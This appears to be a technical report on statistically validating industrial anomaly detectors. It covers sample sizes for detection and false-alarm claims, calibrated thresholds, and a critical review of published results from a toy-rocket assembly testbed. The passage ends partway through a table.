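If the true miss rate were any higher, more than 95 in 100 tests of this length would turn up at least one miss. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave the rule as a reminder to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it for more than 30 cases.

The rule also works for false alarms, with good products in place of faulty ones. The table gives exact numbers and the longer test a plant needs if it allows one error.

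| Claim, at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate of at least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Detection rate of at least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Detection rate of at least 99% | 299 | 473 |
| False-alarm rate of at most 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The 29 in the top row is also the number of flawed specimens that NASA requires in one of its methods for testing crack inspections. If half the cycles were faulty, a 60-trial test like those on Neuromeka's motor line would support a claim of only about 90 per cent detection, even with no misses.

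A detector needs to be much better than its claimed rate to have a good chance of passing. One that catches 95 per cent of faults would get through 59 trials without a miss only about one time in twenty. A detector would need to catch 98.8 per cent to have an even chance. One that misses a single fault in 59 may still catch 95 per cent overall, but the test can't support that claim.

A longer test that allows some errors is less likely to fail a good detector. On the example line, stopping for every alarm is worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate is below about 0.29 per cent. Testing about 1,050 good units without a false alarm would establish that with 95 per cent confidence, but a detector with a true rate of 0.1 per cent would fail such a test about two times in three. If the plant instead tests 10,000 good units, which is one day's output, and allows up to 19 false alarms, the same detector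 passes more than 99 times in 100, with the same confidence. The plant has little to check, because only flagged units can be false alarms.

### Setting a threshold from ranked scores

So far the threshold has been fixed before the test. A plant can also use normal cases to choose it, but picking the lowest threshold that meets the target false-alarm rate on those cases is unreliable. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and chose a threshold this way in each, with a target of no more than 5 per cent. Only about half of those thresholds kept the true false-alarm rate below 5 per cent. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several subsets of the data, did no better.

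Their solution leaves a margin whose size depends on the number of cases:

1. Train the detector and then leave it unchanged.
2. Score n new normal cases that played no part in the training.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, α, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ.
5. Find the lowest rank k that satisfies the formula below, and raise an alarm only for scores above the k-th score.

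Σ C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j) ≤ δ, summed from j = k to j = n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j cases out of n. Each of the n scores has a 1 − α chance of falling below the level that exactly a share α of all normal production would exceed. The plant's threshold is too low only if at least k of the n scores fall below that level, and the sum is the probability that this happens.

With 150 normal cases, a limit of 10 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, k is 142, so eight of the 150 scores are above the threshold. The obvious method would leave 15 above it. The extra margin means that some faults with middling scores go undetected.

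The strictest threshold available is the highest of the n scores. It is too low only if all n scores fall below the imagined limit, which has probability (1 − α)^n. This is the zero-error formula, so the minimum number of normal cases is again 59 for a 5 per cent limit, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. Grambow and colleagues set this kind of threshold separately for each signal, so the chances of a false alarm add up as they do over Ford's five test phases.

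The method is distribution-free, meaning it makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation* (Umsonst, Ruths and Sandberg, 2021) applied the same idea to fault detectors, using simulated data and measurements from a laboratory temperature controller.

### The average guarantee of conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also ranks a new score among normal ones, but its usual guarantee is weaker. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the calculation. With n normal scores set aside for calibration, the new case gets

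p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if the p-value is at most α. If the new case is normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α.

That chance is an average over all the calibration sets the plant might have collected. The plant has only one expensive set, which it uses for every product, so it can learn little from the average about how its own detector will behave. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the method can be systematically wrong for users with "unlucky" calibration sets.

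*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the true false-alarm rate for a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution, so the size of the problem can be calculated. With 150 normal cases and a 10 per cent target, 14 scores lie above the conformal threshold instead of eight. The false-alarm rate averages 9.9 per cent over many calibration sets, but it exceeds 10 per cent for nearly half of them and 14 per cent for about one in twenty.

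| Highest false-alarm rate | Normal cases for the average guarantee | Normal cases for 95% confidence in one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These are minimums, at which the threshold is the highest score. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes. That is reasonable for a target of 10 per cent. For a target of 0.1 per cent, about 37 per cent of plants using 1,000 cases would have error rates above the target, and 5 per cent would have rates above three times the target.

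A guarantee about the average false alarm rate could be enough for a company that calibrates hundreds of similar lines and pays for all their false alarms, since thresholds that produce too many would be roughly offset by thresholds that produce few. The manager of a single line needs the stronger guarantee. Hennhöfer and colleagues include a version of it in their software, but warn that using it usually means detecting fewer real anomalies.

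### Deng's test with 150 calibration images

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) tests the ranked-score method on two public sets of factory images. The main set, ISP-AD, contains real production defects photographed with three optical methods. Deng concentrates on its 120 images of very small defects, called point defects.

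The study compared three detectors built on pretrained image networks: PatchCore, a detector using the DINOv2 network, and one modelled on PaDiM, an earlier method. Deng trained each detector on 300 normal images, used another 150 to set a threshold intended to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and measured the actual rate on 200 more. The study repeated everything with three different divisions of the normal images. Each range in the table covers the three optical methods.

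| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Point defects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.752–0.893 | 6.5–6.8% | 13.0–35.0% |
| DINOv2 | 0.927–0.974 | 5.3–6.8% | 56.5–70.7% |
| PaDiM-style | 0.633–0.923 | 4.8–6.8% | 8.9–31.3% |

The false-alarm rates stayed within the limit, but the detectors missed many defects. Even the DINOv2 detector with an AUROC of 0.974 detected only 70.7 per cent of point defects. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Deng calculated the AUROC over every kind of anomaly in the set. Still, a buyer who saw only the AUROC would hardly expect the detector to miss so many point defects.

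The 70.7 per cent is an average over the three divisions of the data. Of the same 33 point defects, the detector found 15 (45.5 per cent) in one division and 29 (87.9 per cent) in another. Only the normal images differed, and AUROC changed by just 0.006. A plant that collected one set of normal images could have ended up with either detector, and its staff could not have determined which from false-alarm tests.

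Deng also calculated the lowest false-alarm rate that 150 normal images can support at 95 per cent confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/150) = 1.98 per cent

Setting the threshold at the highest of the 150 scores gives only 78 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is within a 1 per cent limit. On the example line, a rate of 1.98 per cent would mean about 198 false alarms a day. Diverting units would still save money at that rate, but stopping the line would not. A threshold for stopping the line needs at least 1,050 normal cases, seven times as many as Deng had. Deng considers the 10 per cent rate suitable for benchmarks or for screening that people review, but does not recommend it for production in general.

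The other image set, Magnetic Tile Defect, had 786 normal images left over to check each threshold. Two detectors with three divisions each gave six thresholds. Five kept the false-alarm rate below 10 per cent, but with the sixth it was 12.3 per cent. The guarantee allows a small share of thresholds to fail, so this result doesn't contradict it. If the six had been independent, the chance of at least one failure would have been about 17 per cent.

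### Whether the alarm points at the defect

A detector can flag a faulty product for the wrong reason. Researchers often check for this by seeing whether the highest-scoring part of the image overlaps the outline a person drew around the defect. In the ISP-AD images, the two overlapped in 230 of 378 alarms.

Such overlaps can happen by chance if most defects lie in the same part of the image. A detector that always gave its highest score near the centre would appear to find every central defect. Deng therefore compared each detector's high-scoring areas with the correct outline and with outlines from other defective images. Subtracting the second overlap rate from the first leaves the part of the rate that depends on the individual defect.

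The DINOv2 detector with the AUROC of 0.974 had rates of 68.7 per cent with the right outlines and 68.0 per cent with the wrong ones. Only one of the nine combinations of detector and optical method showed a clear difference, 38.2 against 12.3 per cent. On the magnetic tiles, both detectors did better than chance, by 20 and 23 percentage points. Most of that advantage remained when Deng swapped outlines only between defects of the same class.

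The small differences on ISP-AD don't prove that the detectors were responding to the wrong thing. If every defect is in the same place, a detector that locates each one perfectly will also overlap the outlines from other images. The test can't distinguish that detector from one that always favours the same spot, but engineers could do so by deliberately introducing defects in unusual positions. The distinction matters little for diverting a product, but a robot that repairs the defect needs its location.

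### One product counts as one trial

All these bounds assume independent trials. A camera that films a product for two seconds at 30 frames a second produces 60 images. If the product lacks a part and the detector raises an alarm on every frame, the plant has still tested only one missing part. The frames share a product, position and lighting, so a detector that succeeds on one will probably succeed on the rest.

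*Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about people who inspect X-rays of welds. If four inspectors each examine the same 100 flaws, the results contain less information than results from 400 different flaws, so treating them as 400 independent trials makes the margin of error too narrow.

In their experiment, five inspectors looked twice at images containing 105 simulated cracks. The depth a crack needed before an inspector would notice it varied with a standard deviation of about 15 microns from crack to crack, 4 microns from inspector to inspector, and 2 microns between repeated looks. The researchers therefore learn far more from a new crack than from another look at an old one. Software should vary even less than a person does between looks at nearly identical frames.

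A standard formula gives the approximate number of independent trials. For N products with m frames each, and a correlation ρ between the results for frames of the same product, it is

N × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Fifty frames from each of 20 products make 1,000 images. With a correlation of 0.9, they are worth about 22 independent trials.

The simplest remedy is to give each product one score, such as the highest from any of its frames, and rank those scores. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) does something similar with an inspection robot. It sets thresholds from whole runs and trims the videos to equal length so that no run has more influence than another. Its false-alarm rate is therefore per run, which is more useful than a rate per frame when a single frame above the threshold is enough to stop the robot.

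Separate products may not be independent either. The 10,000 units the example line makes in a day might all share one lamp setting and one delivery of parts. If a shiny batch of parts causes false alarms, it will cause them on many units at once. Deng advises setting thresholds by batch where images from a batch resemble each other. A plant should therefore spread its 3,000 good units over many shifts and deliveries, and may need more units than the formula gives.

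### Each fault type and size needs its own count

A test on 59 missing brackets does not measure how well a system detects missing washers. Neuromeka's fuller monitoring covers eight kinds of anomaly, so supporting a 95 per cent detection rate for each would take 472 seeded faults, 59 of each kind, without a miss.

A low overall miss rate can hide a higher one in a single category. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, set thresholds from the ranked scores of images that showed fire or smoke, aiming to miss no more than 5 per cent of them. Two detectors met the target on average, catching over 99 per cent of images with both fire and smoke but only 91.8 and 91.4 per cent of those with smoke alone. Setting the threshold to miss only 1 per cent overall caused false alarms on 6.7 to 21.9 per cent of harmless images. Some of the missed images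 had a score of zero, so no useful threshold could have caught them.

The size of a fault matters in the same way. Engineers who test crack inspections therefore use a probability-of-detection curve, which gives the chance of detecting a flaw of each size. They run the inspection on many flaws of known size, then fit the curve to the hits and misses. A common summary is the flaw size at which the curve reaches 90 per cent. A more cautious one uses the curve's lower 95 per cent confidence limit instead of the curve itself.

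Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, fitted such a curve to a neural network's results on 239 images of bridge cracks. With crack length a in millimetres and p for the chance of detection, it is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.890 + 0.858 × ln a

| Crack length | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10 mm | 52% |
| 50 mm | 81% |
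| 117 mm | 90% |
| 150 mm | 92% |

The network missed about 10 per cent of cracks overall, at a threshold that gave false detections in 20 per cent of images. It missed nearly half of the 10 mm cracks, which a bridge owner could not tell from the overall figure. The true miss rate for small cracks could be higher, because the data set contains only cracks that an inspector had already found and measured.

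Detection also improved with image resolution. Kompanets and colleagues wanted a separate curve for each of four resolution ranges and cited a recommended minimum of 60 samples per curve. They didn't have enough samples, so they added copies of each image at a half and a quarter of its resolution. The copies show the effect of a poorer camera, but they contain the same 239 cracks, so they can't replace images of new cracks.

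On an assembly line, the equivalent of crack length might be the size of the missing part or how far a plug is from being fully inserted. The useful test cases are in the range where detection is uncertain. Large, obvious faults are easy to make, but guidance from AFGROW, a program for predicting crack growth in aircraft, warns that very large cracks add almost no precision to the curve because any method would find them.

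A plant that cares about only one fault size can seed 59 faults of the smallest size that matters and apply the zero-error bound instead of fitting a curve. According to AFGROW, NASA uses this approach to qualify suppliers' inspections, while the US Air Force prefers the full curve because it is more useful. One size is often enough when the fault is a missing part, because the part is either there or not.

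### Drift voids the guarantee

A threshold set from ranked scores is valid only while normal production resembles the normal cases used to set it. A new lamp can therefore void the false-alarm limit immediately, even if the plant collected many thousands of cases under the old one. Retraining the detector can also void the limit, because the old scores came from a different model. Deng recommends considering a new calibration after any change to the detector, camera, lighting, tooling, material or process.

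A plant can correct for some changes without starting again. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a method that gives more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble current production. If a plant now makes more of its large product model and fewer of its small one, it can give more weight to the scores from the large model. The method can't help with a product model that was absent from the calibration set.

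A plant can also watch the p-values for drift. One method that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe starts a running product at 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/√p for each new p-value. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, while anything above 0.25 reduces it. As long as nothing has changed, the product has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row would take it from 1 to 125.

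The 1 per cent limit holds only if each p-value is valid given all the earlier ones, and reusing one fixed calibration set doesn't ensure that. The method also can't distinguish a failing lamp from a run of real faults. If a film of dust on the lens hides small gaps without raising the scores of good products, the p-values will look normal even though the detector is missing faults. Repeating a few seeded faults every week would check detection more directly.

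### When real faults are too rare to collect

Measuring the false-alarm rate requires only good products, and the example line makes 3,000 of those in about seven hours. Measuring the missed-fault rate requires examples of the fault, and it may be impossible to collect 299 of them if the fault hardly ever happens.

Collecting enough faulty units to measure how often a detector misses faults can take months. If one unit in 10,000 lacks a particular part, the line takes about two months to produce 59 examples and ten months to produce 299. Someone would also have to inspect every unit the detector passed. If the plant waited for only ten natural faults and the detector caught them all, the result would support a detection rate of just 74 per cent. *Topography scanning as a part of process monitoring* (2026), on defect detection in power cables, reports that real defects are hard to gather and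 that production lines differ slightly. Its system therefore allows further tuning on site. Examples from another factory are useful for training the detector, but they don't establish its detection rate on this line.

Seeding faults is the usual answer, and it suits missing parts well because removing a screw creates a real fault. The test can also cover the whole response, including whether the diverter gate moves in time. Other faults are harder to imitate. Xia and colleagues note that the neat notches engineers cut into test pieces don't reproduce the irregular cracks that come with age. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) adds that flawed test samples are costly, so researchers get as much use as they can from each one.

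Synthetic faults, which researchers create by editing or simulating sensor data, cost much less than real ones. Xia and colleagues could vary the depth, width and position of their 105 cracks, which would have been very expensive in real welds. They stress that a simulator needs checking against measurements. In one example, theirs agreed with experiment to within about 2 per cent, but it would be much less accurate for thick steel if it left out scattered X-rays, which can make up half of what reaches the detector.

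| Source of faults | What it tests well | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Natural faults | Faults as they really occur on this line | Rare types, and any fault that a later inspection also misses |
| Seeded faults | Sensor, detector and automatic response together | Natural wear, unusual causes and faults nobody thought to seed |
| Synthetic faults | Many sizes, positions and conditions | The real sensor, the timing of the response and any effect the simulation omits |

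A plant can combine synthetic, seeded and natural faults. It might use synthetic faults to find the sizes and positions where detection becomes uncertain, then seed faults in 59 real products at the hardest combination that matters. Natural faults that turn up during shadow running would show whether the seeded ones were realistic. If the detector catches all 59 seeded faults but misses two of the first five natural ones, the plant should suspect that the seeded faults were unrealistic.

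A test that uses seeded faults also needs to include good products. Prosser (2023), reviewing a reanalysis of crack tests from the 1970s, lists the lack of flaw-free specimens among the tests' problems. The tests therefore gave no estimate of how often inspectors reported cracks that weren't there, and an inspector who called every specimen cracked would have had a perfect detection rate.

The rarity of faults matters more when a detector replaces existing inspection than when it is added to it. If the plant keeps the inspection, a fault the detector misses leaves it no worse off than before, so most of the evidence it needs concerns false alarms. If it removes the inspection, every missed fault that the inspectors would have caught is a new loss. The plant then needs the 59 or 299 faults of each type to test the detector first, and should keep the inspection if it can't obtain them.

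## Laboratory assembly lines with parts removed on purpose

Researchers at the University of South Carolina repeatedly removed parts by hand on Future Factories, their laboratory assembly line. They published the recordings, and colleagues at the university have since used them to build several detectors. One of these, NSF-MAP, has a reported accuracy of 93 per cent at predicting missing parts half a second ahead. That figure depends on what counts as a prediction and how the researchers divided their data, so it may not be enough to justify letting the detector stop a robot.

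### A toy rocket with missing parts

The product is a toy rocket with a base, two body sections and a nose cone. One robot puts a tray of loose parts on a conveyor. A second takes out the body sections and hands them to a third, which stacks them on the base, adds the nose cone and returns the rocket to the tray. A fourth takes the rocket apart and sends the tray back to the start, completing one cycle. Harik and colleagues ran the line for 30 hours in December 2023. In some cycles, staff took parts off the tray by hand, so the robots built an incomplete rocket.

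Harik and colleagues gave each cycle a single label, but Shyalika and colleagues wanted one for every moment. They divided the cycle into 21 states and used a mapping from experts on the line to decide which missing parts count as faults in each state. A missing nose cone, for example, counts only from state 8 onward. Staff had removed parts in only three combinations, but the new labels have six fault classes, probably because the label for a rocket missing several parts changes as the robots reach each missing part.

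| Missing parts | Share of the 166,001 records |
|---|---|
| None | 54.7% |
| Nose cone | 11.6% |
| Nose cone and body 2 | 15.2% |
| Nose cone and both bodies | 16.0% |
| Body 1 | 1.1% |
| Body 2 | 0.65% |
| Both bodies | 0.65% |

A record contains the sensor readings and camera images from one moment. The 285 cycles average 582 records each, or about five minutes. Each state has about 28 records.

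### How NSF-MAP works

NSF-MAP is "neurosymbolic", meaning that it combines neural networks with explicit knowledge about the process. It makes each prediction in four steps:

1. A sensor network turns the current record into a list of features. Its input is only three numbers: two sensor readings and the current fault label.
2. In states 4 and 9, where the cameras can see the rocket, an image network called EfficientNet turns a cropped picture of it into a second list.
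3. A further network combines the two lists and outputs the next record, which consists of the next two readings and the next label. In the other 19 states it uses the sensor features alone.
4. A classification layer converts the predicted label into one of the seven classes in the table.

The researchers then made two changes to the training. They froze the encoder, the part of the sensor network that reads the record, so that training adjusted only the later parts. They also added a penalty based on the range of readings that experts expect from each sensor in each state. The penalty applies when the predicted readings and the predicted label contradict each other. In the equations of Shyalika and colleagues, it amounts to

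loss = weighted squared error + λ × P

If the model predicts a fault, P is the number of sensors whose predicted readings are within the expected range. If it predicts no fault, P is the number outside the range. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

With two sensors, this penalty sometimes doesn't favor either label. If a missing part puts one reading outside its range and leaves the other inside, P is 1 whichever label the model predicts.

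### The reported accuracy

Shyalika and colleagues trained each version on 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the other 20 per cent, then repeated the experiment with a 60–40 split.

| Model | Accuracy, 80–20 split | Accuracy, 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors only | 63% | 53% |
| Sensors and images | 72% | 64% |
| Same, with frozen encoder | 88% | 80% |
| Same, with frozen encoder and range penalty | 93% | 83% |
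| Images only, detecting the present state | 97% | 87% |

A model that always predicted "nothing missing" would score about 55 per cent, because both test sets have the same mix of labels as the full data. The sensor-only model scored lower than that on the 60–40 split.

The image model in the last row had an easier task than the full NSF-MAP model. It classified 3,119 pictures from the two states where the rocket is visible, and only had to recognise what each picture showed. The full model classified 33,201 records from all 21 states.

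Accuracy fell from 72 to 64 per cent when the researchers replaced the images with blanks, a surprisingly large drop given that at most 9 per cent of records have usable images. For the images alone to explain it, the model would have to get nearly all of those records right with the images and wrong without them.

The 60–40 figures, which show a drop from 93 to 83 per cent with less training data, look unreliable. Precision fell by exactly ten points for all seven models the researchers compared, and the standard deviations stayed the same. Recall weighted by class size should equal accuracy, but for two of the models the figures differ by two points. Shyalika and colleagues explain neither pattern, so a plant has little reason to rely on the size of the drop. If the drop were real, it would be a concern, because 60 per cent of the data is still about 171 cycles.

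### What the model predicts

*Time Series Foundational Models* (Shyalika, Bagga and colleagues, 2025) defines prediction as identifying an anomalous event beforehand. NSF-MAP predicts only the label of the next record, and the part is often already missing by then, because staff must take it off the tray before the robot reaches for it. The label changes later, when the cycle enters a state in which the experts count that part as missing. NSF-MAP therefore predicts when a label will change, not that a part will go missing.

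An ordinary detector could give a much earlier warning. If staff removed the nose cone before the cycle began, a camera above the tray could show the empty spot immediately. The label would not change until state 8, about 100 seconds later if the states are of average length.

The next label is also easy to predict because labels seldom change. The 285 cycles contain 5,985 states in total. If the label changes only when the state does, at most 3.6 per cent of records have a different label from the record before. A rule that repeated the last label would then be right at least 96.4 per cent of the time, more often than NSF-MAP. If the label changed twice in every state, the rule would still be right 92.8 per cent of the time.

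NSF-MAP could learn this rule because its inputs include the current label. In an example from Shyalika and colleagues, each record contains two readings and a label, which changes from 0 in the current record to 2 in the next. The published training formula compares the predicted next record with the current one. This would reward copying if taken literally, but it may be a notation error.

The sensor-only model's score also suggests that the models did not simply copy the label. That model had the label too, yet it scored only 63 per cent. It may have failed to learn the rule because sensor readings can be over a thousand while the label is a small number. An error of 1 per cent in a reading of 1,458 adds more than 200 to the squared error, while confusing two neighbouring classes adds 1. Unless the researchers rescaled the numbers, training would have mainly reduced errors in the sensor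 readings.

The public code should show what inputs the models received. A manufacturer considering such a system should also check how it compares with repeating the last label, and how often it is right when the label changes, because a model could miss every change and still score above 96 per cent. Shyalika and colleagues report neither figure.

The label input is also a problem on a live line, where nobody supplies the correct label every half-second. The model could use its own last prediction, but then one mistake might carry over into later records. The researchers don't explain what their live version uses.

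### Whether the test cycles were new to the model

A test on new products should use cycles that the model never saw in training. Shyalika and colleagues describe their split as "cycle-wise", which suggests that they kept each cycle whole, but the size of the test set casts doubt on this. It has 33,201 records, which is a fifth of the 166,001 total, rounded up. Software that splits individual records commonly rounds up this way, whereas whole cycles of about 582 records would rarely add up so closely to a fifth.

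If the researchers divided individual records at random, the training data would include a record from half a second before or after 96 per cent of the test records, showing the same rocket and nearly always carrying the same label. Training on the first 80 per cent of the recording and testing on the rest would be a much fairer test, with the same number of test records. But the researchers say their split keeps the same proportion of faults on both sides, which a single cut would be unlikely to do.

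Even a clean split would leave only about 57 test cycles. Each cycle counts as one trial, so a test with no errors would support only the claim that the error rate is about 5 per cent or lower.

### From wrong records to false alarms

At 93 per cent accuracy and 1.95 records a second, the model would misclassify about 490 records an hour, or 41 per rocket. These errors would include false alarms, missed faults and records where the model names the wrong missing part. The published averages don't separate them, so the share of normal records flagged as faulty could be anywhere from zero to nearly 13 per cent. Shyalika and colleagues give no false-alarm rate per rocket, which a plant would need before letting the model stop the line.

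The averages also give little weight to the less common faults. The classes for body 1 alone, body 2 alone and both bodies make up 2.4 per cent of records, so a model that never recognised any of them would lose only 2.4 percentage points of accuracy.

Missing parts were also far more common than they would be in a factory, with 45 per cent of records in the 30-hour data labelled faulty. *Evaluating the Role of Data Enrichment Approaches Towards Rare Event Analysis* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier six-hour run on the same testbed, in which 1.7 per cent of records were labelled faulty. A model that flagged 93 per cent of faulty records and 7 per cent of normal ones would have a precision of 92 per cent on the 30-hour data but 19 per cent on the earlier run.

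Instead of acting on every record, a plant could make one decision per state, for example by taking the majority of the 28 or so predictions. This would remove scattered errors but not errors that last for a whole state. The researchers don't report which kind is more common, so their accuracy figure can't be converted into an alarm rate for such a system.

### AssemAI and the background problem

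*AssemAI* (Prasad, Shyalika and colleagues, 2024) describes the image detector that NSF-MAP builds on. The cameras took 332,002 pictures, but the rocket and its parts are visible in only two of the 21 states, so only 15,594 were useful. EfficientNet's accuracy was 61.5 per cent on the original pictures and 72.5 per cent on those from the two useful states. It rose to 96 per cent after the researchers cropped the pictures around the rocket and used an object detector to find it.

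The researchers began cropping the pictures after investigating their poor early results. They used Score-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a picture that most influence a network's answer, and found that their models were relying on the background instead of the rocket. If a network had scored well by relying on the background, they might not have noticed the problem until the background changed and the network failed. The fixed crop works because the rocket always stops in the same place, but a knock to the camera could cut part of the rocket out of the picture.

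The 96 per cent probably comes from testing the network on rockets it had already seen in other pictures. Each cycle supplied an average of about 55 pictures, and Prasad and colleagues do not mention keeping them together when dividing the data between training and testing. In each of the five classes, the number of test pictures is within 16 of a fifth of the total. A random split of individual pictures would produce such a close match, but a split of whole cycles rarely would. A network that recognises a rocket from pictures taken moments earlier may do worse on a new rocket.

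AssemAI also checks its predictions against the order of assembly. If the network predicts a missing nose cone in state 4, the check rejects the prediction because that fault can't occur before state 8. Prasad and colleagues found that 106 of 1,145 predictions of a missing nose cone were wrong, as were 51 of 801 predictions of a missing body 2. A plant could use a simple check like this to block an automatic response, but it can't catch wrong predictions that are possible at that point in the cycle.

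The rule could also reject a useful warning. If someone has already taken the nose cone off the tray, a prediction in state 4 that the nose cone is missing is correct and comes nearly a minute early. A plant should therefore base such rules on what can physically happen, not on the labelled start of a fault.

### Pretrained forecasting models on the rocket data

Collecting examples of faults for every new product is slow, so a model that already works on many kinds of sensor data would be useful. Shyalika and colleagues tested several time-series foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on data from other sources. Two of them, TimeGPT and FPT, can detect anomalies directly. The researchers compared them with an autoencoder and with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, after training both on the rocket data.

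| Detector | Precision | Detection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 84% | 6% | 56% |
| FPT | 9% | 84% | 98% |
| Autoencoder | 60% | 61% | 62% |
| XGBoost | 81% | 82% | 81% |

TimeGPT detected only 6 per cent of the faulty records, and only 8 per cent after further training on the rocket data. FPT has the highest accuracy in the table, but about ten of every eleven of its alarms were false.

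The two foundation models can't have been tested on the same mix of records, so the table doesn't compare them fairly. FPT's three figures are consistent with one another only if about 0.2 per cent of its test records were faulty, while TimeGPT's imply about 46 per cent. FPT's result is still informative for a factory, where faults are rare. A detector that never raised an alarm would have classified about 99.8 per cent of FPT's test records correctly.

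XGBoost reached 81 per cent when assessing the current state from 20 measurements, while NSF-MAP reached 93 per cent when predicting the next record from two sensors, the label and an occasional picture. This is another hint that much of NSF-MAP's performance came from the label, although the comparison is loose because the studies used different versions of the recordings.

The foundation-model study also forecast further ahead than NSF-MAP. It averaged forecasts over 96 to 720 steps, or roughly 10 to 72 seconds at ten readings a second. A warning that early could let a robot set a tray aside. But the researchers measured only how far the forecasts were from the real values, and didn't test whether the forecasts would have raised correct alarms.

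### SmartPilot and the live line

*SmartPilot* (Shyalika, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) combines three programs, called agents. PredictX predicts missing parts, ForeSight forecasts production for the next hour, and InfoGuide answers staff questions from equipment manuals. PredictX is NSF-MAP under another name, and its 93 per cent comes from the same test, so that figure is not a second confirmation of the result.

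The researchers report running SmartPilot in two places, the rocket laboratory and a commercial production line for Vegemite, a yeast spread. They describe using only ForeSight and InfoGuide on the Vegemite line. All of PredictX's results come from the toy rocket.

In the user study, ten manufacturing professionals rated the usefulness and clarity of InfoGuide's answers at an average of 4.7 out of 5. They didn't judge whether alarms were correct or whether they would let an alarm stop a machine, so the study doesn't test PredictX either.

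Shyalika and colleagues also write that PredictX reduces downtime and list downtime reduction among their performance measures, but they give no figure for it. They would have to compare stoppages with and without the system to measure it. The recordings are also poorly suited to predicting stoppages, since Harik and colleagues removed the periods when the line was down and kept only complete cycles in the sensor-only version.

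PredictX shows its predictions on a dashboard and explains them to staff by identifying the sensor responsible, its expected range and what the robots were doing at the time. This could help a technician decide where to look. The paper describes no automatic response, so the live system provides no evidence about the effects of stopping the line or diverting a tray.

Shyalika and colleagues' account of installing NSF-MAP on the line is more useful to a plant than the accuracy figure. By then, they report, the training data were eight months old and sensor ranges might have shifted slightly. A shift could make the explanations wrong as well as the predictions, because the explanations depend on the expected ranges. The live data also arrived at a different rate from the training data, which changes how much warning a model gives when it predicts the next record. On a server that delivered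 ten records a second, NSF-MAP's half-second of warning would shrink to a tenth of a second.

The researchers spent considerable effort adjusting the code to the new data. They also found it hard to imitate realistic faults and needed the laboratory's specialists to choose which robots and sensors to test. They say they overcame these problems but report no false-alarm or detection rate for the live system.

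### A more useful test on the same line

On the Future Factories line, unlike in most working plants, researchers can know exactly which part is missing from each rocket. The line uses the same kinds of sensors and controllers as factories, and a needless stop affects no customers. The team could therefore test a full response to a fault. For example, the robot could set the tray aside when a gripper closes on nothing, and the researchers could record whether it did so in time and how often it set aside a complete rocket.

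Such a test would take about 33 hours. With a threshold fixed in advance, 299 complete rockets without a false alarm would support a false-alarm rate of at most 1 per cent per rocket, and 59 rockets without a nose cone, all detected, would support a detection rate of at least 95 per cent for that fault. That is 358 cycles in total, and Harik and colleagues recorded 325 complete cycles in 30 hours.

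The result would apply only to conditions like those in the run. The line reuses the same parts in every cycle, so the recordings contain little of the variation that new deliveries bring to a factory. Repeating the run months later, with new parts and without adjusting the model, would show how much the error rates change. The researchers could have done this when they installed a model trained on eight-month-old data, but they adjusted the code to suit the new data and published no error rates from before or after the change.

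## Tests on recorded factory images and sensor data

Most published tests of anomaly detectors use recordings. Researchers train a detector on stored normal images or readings, then score it on normal and faulty cases it hasn't seen. Detectors are easy to compare this way because they are all scored on the same cases. But no alarm stops a machine or diverts a part, so these tests can't show whether a response would have worked. A plant can use them to get a rough estimate of how often a detector errs, provided the researchers fix a threshold and the recordings resemble production.

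### Shiny metal parts at Los Alamos

The standard image benchmark is MVTec AD, a public collection of product photographs with outlines of the defects. Detectors usually do well on it. In *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026) found detectors less reliable on BowTie, a set of photographs of shiny metal parts from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Many of the defects in BowTie are tiny, and scratches blend in with reflections.

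The photographs fall into three groups with different colouring. For each group, the researchers trained 19 detectors on about 300 photographs of good parts. They chose each detector's threshold using a second set of good and defective parts, then scored the detector on a third. Their main measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for finding defective parts and for recognising good ones.

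EfficientAD did best on two of the three groups and PatchCore on the third. EfficientAD looks for disagreement between networks that agree on normal images, while PatchCore compares patches of each image with stored normal patches. The test sets are so small that only one set of counts fits each detector's published scores.

| Image group | Best detector | Macro F1 | Defects caught | False alarms |
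|---|---|---|---|---|
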